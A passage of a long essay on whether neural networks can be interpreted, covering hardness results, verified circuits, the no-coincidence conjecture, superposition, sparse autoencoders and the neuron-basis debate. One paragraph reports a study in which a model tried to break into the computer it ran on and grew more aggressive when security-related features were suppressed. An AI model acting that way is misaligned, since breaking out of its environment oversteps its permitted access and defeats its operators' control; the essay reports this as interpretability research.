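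Neural networks do worst overall, as most people would expect. But the second question is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, a model people often recommend because anyone can follow its branches. A proof that one question about a class of models is hard therefore doesn't show that people can't understand those models. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their notion of interpretability can be compared with common opinion, not that it is the right one.

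Later results fit common opinion less well. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines models that combine the votes of simpler ones. It shows that questions of this kind are hard even for just two linear models voting together, but many are easy for a small number of decision trees.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, examined what it takes to prove that a model can do without one of its inputs, which in general is as hard as proving that an NP-hard search has no solution. Simas's example was a program that recognises digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary to do so over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Simas could establish this without trying every combination because the program was known in advance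 to be a decision tree, whose branches divide the combinations into groups that each get a single prediction.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems are about worst-case hardness. They show that every efficient method fails on some networks, but nobody might ever train those networks. Somebody designed the people-and-pairs network to encode a difficult puzzle.

A similar theorem applies to training. In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP) to decide whether a network with two hidden neurons can classify a given set of examples perfectly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this does not imply that training problems in practice are hard. Developers now routinely train networks with billions of weights by using networks much larger than the task needs and accepting a small error instead of insisting on the best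 possible weights. Interpretability researchers could make similar concessions, such as accepting circuits that are larger than necessary.

The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables when they check chip designs, because those formulas have a lot of structure that solvers can exploit. The same solvers fail on some specially built formulas with a few hundred variables. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many questions about circuits on a known input can be translated efficiently into satisfiability problems, so researchers can try these solvers on them.

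Training may also produce networks with helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that turn out to be unfaithful. That evidence is ambiguous, since imperfect methods would also give poor results on easy problems. Nanda's adding network had very helpful structure, with a few frequencies that stood out once someone looked for waves. But cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some specially built networks can hide a property from any efficient inspector. So no efficient method can work on every network, and optimism has to rest on facts about training.

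### Circuits with guarantees

One way to find out how hard trained networks are to analyze is to try to get guaranteed answers about them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small image-recognition networks used as benchmarks for verification tools. Starting from the whole network, they tried removing one component at a time. They kept each removal only if a verifier proved that the remaining circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every possible small change to a set of images. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with tests on sampled images instead of proofs.

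| Images | Time with sampling | Time with proofs | Circuit size with sampling | Circuit size with proofs | Sampled circuits that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
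| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The sizes are averages, counted in neurons for the digits and in filters for the rest. A filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern all over an image. The circuits found with proofs were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, and all of them worked throughout the range of small changes. Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in that range. Searching with proofs took thousands of times longer.

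Hadad and colleagues also looked for the smallest possible circuits. Their method finds small sets of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of each set. In the ten-neuron network above, removing the input, the output, A, B or C changes the answer, and so does removing any two pair neurons. Every sufficient circuit must therefore include those five neurons and at least three of the four pair neurons, which sets a lower bound of eight neurons without any search through groups of people. Finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every such set is NP-complete in general, but solvers often manage it. In some of their runs, the lower bound equalled the size of the circuit they had already found, which proved that no smaller circuit exists.

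Guarantees for language models are much more limited. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. They proved limits on how much the rewritten activations can differ from the real ones in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Verifiers could not handle the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately. Training one layer's autoencoder to be easier to verify lowered the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive the change of words. This may be partly because the model itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

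*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves similar statements about attention, such as which words a model attends to most across a bounded range of inputs.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation a proof needs. Suppose a small transformer is trained to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. We could prove how accurate it is by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists, but each extra number in the list would multiply the number of lists by 64. If we could show from the weights that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, one argument would cover many lists at once.

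Gross and colleagues tested this idea on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They wrote several kinds of proof that set a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and measured how much computation each took to check. Proofs that used less knowledge of the mechanism tended to be longer. Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees. The parts of the proofs that nobody could shorten seemed to correspond to parts of the model that nobody understood.

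This lets us measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof and how much accuracy the proof still guarantees. It also makes a vague story harder to pass off as an explanation, because a vague story doesn't shorten the proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work extended the approach to modular addition and other group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to applying the approach to larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The 2026 paper explores deriving them from a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) trained on the model.

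### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, asks whether every sufficiently surprising property of a computation has an explanation that a machine could check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed a similar principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about logic circuits.

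The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take in 3n bits and output 3n bits, with a different output for every input. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the probability of none would be around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for a simple reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

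According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that reads a circuit and a hint whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. Every circuit with the property has some hint that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. The hint serves as an explanation, but it may not be a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that lack the property. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a search of this kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this claim is false.

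Nobody has settled the weaker version, as far as its proponents report. In a discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. The center suspects that the principle, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that a weak form implies much stronger ones, given one further assumption. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that certain wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs, then proposes a version of the conjecture about neural networks.

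The center cares about the conjecture because a trained network's low error is also a surprising property, which a network with random weights would almost never have. If the conjecture is false, the center might give up its belief that networks can be explained in its sense. But an explanation in that sense doesn't have to be one a human can understand. The conjecture also doesn't address how hard the hint is to find, so it could be true even if every search for explanations were impractically slow.

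The center has since moved to a more practical goal. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) want to use a network's internal structure to estimate its behaviour better than random testing can. They report progress on networks with random weights and on small trained networks with two layers. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, then use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Detecting structure during training could avoid some of the search for it in the finished weights.

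### How fast the cost grows

To settle whether hardness matters in practice, researchers would need to measure how the computation needed to find a verified explanation grows with the size of trained networks. Hadad and colleagues' run times don't isolate the effect of size, because their four networks also differ in task and design. A better study would train one type of network on one task at many sizes. At each size, researchers would record the computation needed to find a circuit and, separately, to prove that it is faithful, with the same error allowed throughout.

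Researchers would then repeat the measurements on untrained networks and on networks built to encode hard puzzles. If the computation needed grew very quickly on the puzzle networks but slowly on the trained ones, training would be producing easier cases. If it also grew very quickly on the trained networks, whatever method researchers used, the worst-case theorems would be a good guide to practice.

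Even efficient methods could be too slow, because a fixed power of the network's size can still be a very large number. Finding a guaranteed circuit for the taxiing network took three minutes. If computing time grew in proportion to size, a network a million times larger would take about six years of computing, which many machines could share. If it grew with the square of the size, that network would take nearly six million years.

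## Does superposition mix a network's concepts beyond separation?

A search for circuits, however fast, is only useful if the parts it finds mean something on their own. Neurons are the obvious candidates. In the early layers of image-recognition networks, many neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are polysemantic, we learn little about what a network has recognised from knowing which neurons are active.

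The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw. A sceptic can argue that superposition makes networks impossible to understand, because many concepts share the same numbers and are mixed like stirred paints, so no tool can separate them.

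### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features. Two activations can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet, with one neuron's activation as the horizontal coordinate and the other's as the vertical. Give each feature its own direction, with 120° between any two:

- feature 1 is (1, 0);
- feature 2 is (−0.5, 0.87);
- feature 3 is (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are active, their arrows add together. Both neurons are polysemantic because the first changes with all three features and the second with two.

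A network can read a feature back by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. When one feature is active alone at strength 1, this gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, because their directions partly oppose it. A neuron that turns negative numbers into zero removes the unwanted −0.5s.

| Active features | Readouts | After discarding negatives |
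|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1 at double strength, and feature 2 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. If two equally strong features are active, each is recovered at half its strength. If one is twice as strong as the other, the weaker one is not recovered at all.

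The strengths of two active features can still be recovered exactly, though. The lowest of the three readouts always belongs to the inactive feature. If the other two features have strengths x and y, their readouts are x − y/2 and y − x/2, and solving those two equations gives the strengths. Readouts of 1.5 and 0, for example, can only come from strengths of 2 and 1. When all three features are active, the strengths can't be recovered, because the three arrows cancel, so adding the same amount to every feature leaves the activations unchanged.

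Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and rebuild them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

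### Room for a million directions

Large networks have far more room than this example suggests. A list of n activations has space for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for a huge number of nearly perpendicular ones. Even two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular when n is large. The readout of one from the other is a sum of n products, each around 1/n in size and as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1/√n. For 4,096 activations, a common number in language models, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

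With n activations, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than 0.2 is at most 2e^(−0.02n), which is about 5 × 10⁻³⁶ for n = 4,096. Among 10¹⁷ random directions at that size, every pair would therefore very probably be within 12° of perpendicular.

Suppose a network stores a million features in this way and that 50 are active, each at strength 1. The small overlaps add up to noise of about √50/64, or 0.11, in every readout. Counting a feature as active when its readout exceeds 0.6 would usually classify all million correctly. With 1,000 active features, the noise would be about 0.5, and the method would fail.

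Better methods can recover the strengths exactly. In 2006, Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, proved that if k out of N features are active, a small multiple of k × ln(N/k) measurements is normally enough. For 50 out of a million, k × ln(N/k) is about 500. The method efficiently finds the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the measurements. It requires knowing the features' directions beforehand, but later theorems show that unknown directions can also be recovered from enough examples, provided the features are sparse, fairly independent of one another and stored in nearly perpendicular directions.

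Superposition therefore does not make it impossible in principle to separate a network's concepts. The comparison with paint also fails because the network's later layers have to use the stored features. Some calculation on the activations can extract any feature those layers can use, and an explanation can leave out a feature they cannot use because its information is lost. The remaining argument is empirical. The features of real networks might not be sparse enough, or might not be directions at all, and researchers might be unable to find them.

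A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes. In the simplest, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons store two features as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. The directions are perpendicular, so anyone who knows them can separate the features without error.

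### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find the directions, most researchers have used a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations h from the network under study and computes a much longer list f = max(0, Ah + b), in which each entry stands for one candidate feature. Then it tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ = Df + c. The columns of D are the candidate directions. Training adjusts A, b, D and c over millions of examples to make this quantity small:

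|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer versions keep the k largest entries and set the others to zero. Researchers or a language model then label each entry based on the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder.

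The encoder computes each entry in a single step, much like the simple readout in the triangle, so it can get strengths wrong even when it has found the right directions. This defect can be fixed. A more serious concern is that the directions may not be the ones the network uses, because the training objective rewards short lists that reconstruct the activations well and does not measure what later layers do with them.

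### Are the features real?

If a sparse autoencoder discovered a network's own features, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B by training autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. About 30% of the features matched. Autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one above were more consistent than those that keep only the k largest entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete inventory of what the model uses. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same AI also reported different results, and features with crisp labels became vaguer on closer inspection. For example, a supposed "God" feature might also respond to any awe-inspiring text.

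The features on the list also depend on how long the list is. In 2023, Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A small autoencoder found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one found three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. By itself it is not a flaw, because the longer list shows more detail, as a larger-scale map does.

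Absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a feature which seemed to mean "this word begins with S" was inactive on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encoded its first letter. The penalty on active entries causes this, since the penalty is smaller when one entry encodes both facts than when two do. A person who trusted the label would be right about most words and have no warning about the exceptions.

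Untrained networks are a useful check here, as they were for flexible alignment maps. In 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. The usual summary scores, including how well automatic labels predicted the features' activity, were often similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that text is made up of sparse features, and a random network passes many of them along. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score is not evidence that most do.

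Autoencoders also miss some of the information in a network's activations. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the missing information was important to its performance.

A label for what activates a feature can also mislead about what the feature does. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's study of cases where its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to break into the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases. When researchers suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it should avoid.

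All of this assumes that a feature is a single direction whose strength can go up and down, but some features take up more than one dimension. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a ring, which needs two. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a vision model's representation of a rabbit that takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. An autoencoder that can only represent features as separate directions would break such a feature into pieces.

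In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that made a language model perform a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two directions each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Neither result should be possible if strength only measured how much of a concept was present. The results show that researchers can't assume a direction means the same thing at every strength, but they don't show that the model's own features behave this way, because Hewitt optimised these directions to have odd effects.

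Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would still have to explain the connections between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson point out that features interact through a limited number of shared dimensions, so a large weight can join two features that are never active together. Such a weight, called an interference weight, looks like part of a circuit but does nothing useful. They trained a one-layer transformer so that they could examine individual interference weights and measure whether each one helped or harmed the model's predictions. Chris Olah had already listed interference weights among the field's next challenges in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

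Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly on many practical tasks. By 2026, several researchers had gone back to the neurons.

### The cat and car neuron, again

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata withdrew two of the examples that had persuaded the field that networks were tangled. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped make both examples famous in *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper with Olah and others. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

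The first example is the neuron for cats and cars, which Cammarata now thinks detects a V shape. In *推翻一切！*, an account for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Gao (高, 2026) explains how the team reached this reading. Researchers had long studied such neurons by generating an image that activates them as strongly as possible. But InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so fur and whiskers appeared in the generated images whether or not the neuron responded to them. The team made the procedure follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what lowers its activation. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the noses of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered its activation.

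Earlier researchers had also looked for a property that cats and cars share. One suggestion was sleekness, but the generated images showed only cats and cars, and no other sleek things such as ferrets or snakes. For years, the failure to find a shared property counted as evidence of superposition, but it now seems more likely to have come from a fault in the images.

The other example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination. Gao reports that the team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut its connections one by one, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object, such as a dog or a car, faces the camera symmetrically. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

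InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data but made ordinary improvements to its architecture, the kind engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. Afterward, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Where the smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, the larger ones had several more specific neurons.

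Superposition should appear when a network has too few neurons for its features. Gao describes how the team tested this by cutting an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons stayed readable and became broader. One, for curves and rings, replaced ten former detectors for curves at different angles. This experiment isn't decisive, because in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a shortage of neurons led to superposition only when features were rarely active. Curves appear in almost every photograph. Shrinking a late layer, where the features are things like particular breeds of dog, would be a harder test, and the small versions of the whole network come closer to it.

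Cammarata argues that most of what still looks polysemantic comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out in small steps. A neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and he counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

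The figures he cites from 2023 are very different. In Anthropic's study of the one-layer model, a rater scored neurons out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on one scale, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. The InceptionV1 comparison is cleaner, though Gao says better tools alone made the original network considerably easier to read.

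Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. But a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. In Gao's illustration, a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up at broccoli. If all of that counts as one job with offshoots, it is hard to see what would count as an arbitrary mixture. Watching neurons grow during training, as Cammarata has done, partly answers this objection, because each step then has to happen in the predicted order.

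### Neurons as a basis

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supplies the measurements that the essay lacks. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. When the researchers sorted each neuron's activations by the circuits involved, they found that most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

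Then AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This last result is the most impressive, since a vague description would be little help in writing such text. The 95% accuracy is less impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. For example, the description "religion" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to baptisms.

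Others have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues showed that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about John the Gospel writer. The neuron would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Part 2, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text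 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The neurons' explanations were less complete and harder for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that this result is due to AlexNet's architecture, which is older than InceptionV1's.

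### What the critics say

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions to the essay. Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the adding network, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

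Combinations of neurons may matter a great deal. Researchers at Transluce, the laboratory behind Arora and colleagues' result, think legible neurons were not enough to explain complex behaviour.

The number of neurons involved makes this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one per second, reading descriptions of all the neurons behind a single token in the largest model would take more than three days. Many questions will involve only a few of these neurons, but the count doesn't support the idea that larger models are simpler to read. The paper also found that the model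 Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when the count includes a group of neurons that Goodfire had left untouched.

Another objection concerns the texts used to describe neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description based on ordinary documents may fail. The post proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, developers' instructions to their models, and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt. The cat and car neuron supports the objection, since a set of images misled good researchers for years.

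### Where superposition may remain

A network's neurons could be free of superposition even if other parts of the network are not. The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers for each token, and about 459,000 neurons write to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata and Elhage may both be correct about different parts of the same model. Balsam likewise expects the residual stream, the neurons and attention to need different tools.

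### Descriptions that have to work together

The 90% figure needs a control. Researchers could take the inputs that most strongly activate each neuron, shuffle them between neurons, and give the real and shuffled lists to the same judge without saying which is which. If the judge found "one main job" in many of the shuffled lists, the audit would mostly be measuring the judge's ability to find themes in unrelated inputs. Random directions and the neurons of an untrained copy could also serve as controls. For the V-shape neuron, the team could show the network cats with the outlines of their heads hidden, and V-shaped objects unlike any in the original set. The neuron should respond only to the V-shaped objects.

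Sparse autoencoders need to be tested on a network whose features are already known. Researchers can build one with more features than neurons, choosing the features themselves and making some of them rings or other shapes. If a method returned different lists of features each time it was run on that network, it would be missing features that exist. If it recovered them reliably there but still returned different lists on language models, the likelier explanation would be that language models have no single list to find.

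Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons from their descriptions one at a time, so their test doesn't settle whether the whole approach fails when neurons work in combination. Small errors could add up when thousands of simulated neurons feed into one another. A stronger test would replace all the neurons in several layers with simulations based on descriptions written beforehand, then measure how well the model still performs on ordinary text and on the unusual kinds that testingthewaters lists. If the model kept most of its performance, the claim that concepts are inseparably mixed would be false for that model. If the descriptions worked for single neurons but failed when used together, the neurons would be readable, but the computation would still lie in combinations that nobody has described.

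## Are human minds too limited to grasp what networks know?

Researchers could separate a network's features perfectly and still find some that mean nothing to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks often solve problems in unintuitive ways, using concepts that are not obvious to people. Some sceptics conclude that the limits of human minds would keep us from understanding networks even with perfect tools.

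### Knowing more than we can tell

In 1966, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to say how, and Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A network also learns from examples rather than stated rules, so what it learns may be just as hard to state.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument in a 2018 interview. He said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* defends Hinton for dismissing the need for explainable AI. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes a related view, that people only make up reasons for their actions afterwards, so we should judge networks by their performance and not expect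 explanations. It adds that few people share this view.

Polanyi's examples show that a skilled person may be unable to state what they know, but someone else may be able to. A cyclist who rides at speed v and leans at an angle θ stays balanced by turning in a circle of radius v²/(g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, which a physicist may know without being able to ride.

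Networks are also easier to examine than people. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) notes that we cannot sample the activations of our own neurons, and that much of our thinking is unconscious. Researchers can record every activation in a network and change any of them, so they don't have to rely on its self-reports.

Hinton's remark is good evidence against a short rule that people could have found by studying photographs, but weaker evidence against a longer explanation found by studying a network that already does the job. The terms of the explanation matter too. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) warns that rules recovered from an image-recognition system might only concern the colour values of individual pixels, which would mean nothing to people. An account of how curve detectors feed into detectors for heads and legs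 would be more useful, though it would not be a simple rule.

Sarkar adds that everyday explanations work without complete self-knowledge. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled" has explained being late, because this gives the cause the listener wanted to know. An explanation of why a car's network failed to detect a pedestrian could also give only the relevant cause, and researchers could test it by changing that supposed cause.

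### Would an explained language model be an expert system?

Quan Cheng, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to turn the history of tacit knowledge into a proof. It depends on a comparison with expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s. Their developers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they said as rules of the form "if this, then that". The proof runs as follows:

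1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of rules that people can read describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

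The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. Step 3 is true if the term covers every possible set of readable rules, however people obtain them. But the evidence for step 4 concerns rules that people wrote by hand. A set of rules that matched a language model on every input would be as capable as the model, so step 4 would be false for it. Cheng would therefore have to prove that no such set exists, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

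The failure of expert systems is better evidence of the limits of interviewing experts than of the limits of human understanding. If experts know more than they can say, rules based on what they say will be incomplete. Readable rules can also outperform the people who write them. Early chess engines were based on human knowledge, but became superhuman by evaluating far more continuations than a person could.

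Even if the proof worked, it would not support Cheng's conclusion. Like Rao's theorem about simpler explanations, it would guarantee only that at least one answer is wrong, and that answer need not involve the model's most valuable abilities.

Step 2 is also doubtful, because explaining a system is different from listing what it does. A table of where a clock's hands point at every moment describes its behaviour completely but doesn't show how the gears move the hands. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats interventions as central to explaining a mechanism. Cheng accepts that such research is valuable and can give people a local understanding of a model, since the proof applies only to complete explanations.

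Cheng also has a deeper reason for thinking that tacit knowledge can't be written down. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. According to Cheng, language and logic are made of discrete symbols and cannot capture variables that continuously depend on one another. Cheng therefore rejects the sociologist Harry Collins's view that bicycle riding can in principle be fully explained by rules, which people just can't calculate fast enough to use.

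Physics gives many counterexamples. Newton's law of gravity describes in one line how each planet's path depends on where all the others are. Cheng counts mathematical formulas as discrete too, but a formula made of discrete symbols can describe a continuous relationship exactly. Also, a network on a digital computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it is discrete too.

### Can a system understand itself?

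Cheng rejects the idea that a language model could explain itself where people can't, arguing that no sufficiently complex formal system can fully describe itself. Cheng cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem for this claim.

Gödel instead proved a result about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. In the theorem's modern form, if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved within it. By a second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's proof relies on the system's ability to describe itself. He gave every formula and proof a number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about the system's own proofs.

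Computer programs can describe themselves completely too. This one, in Python, prints its own code:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

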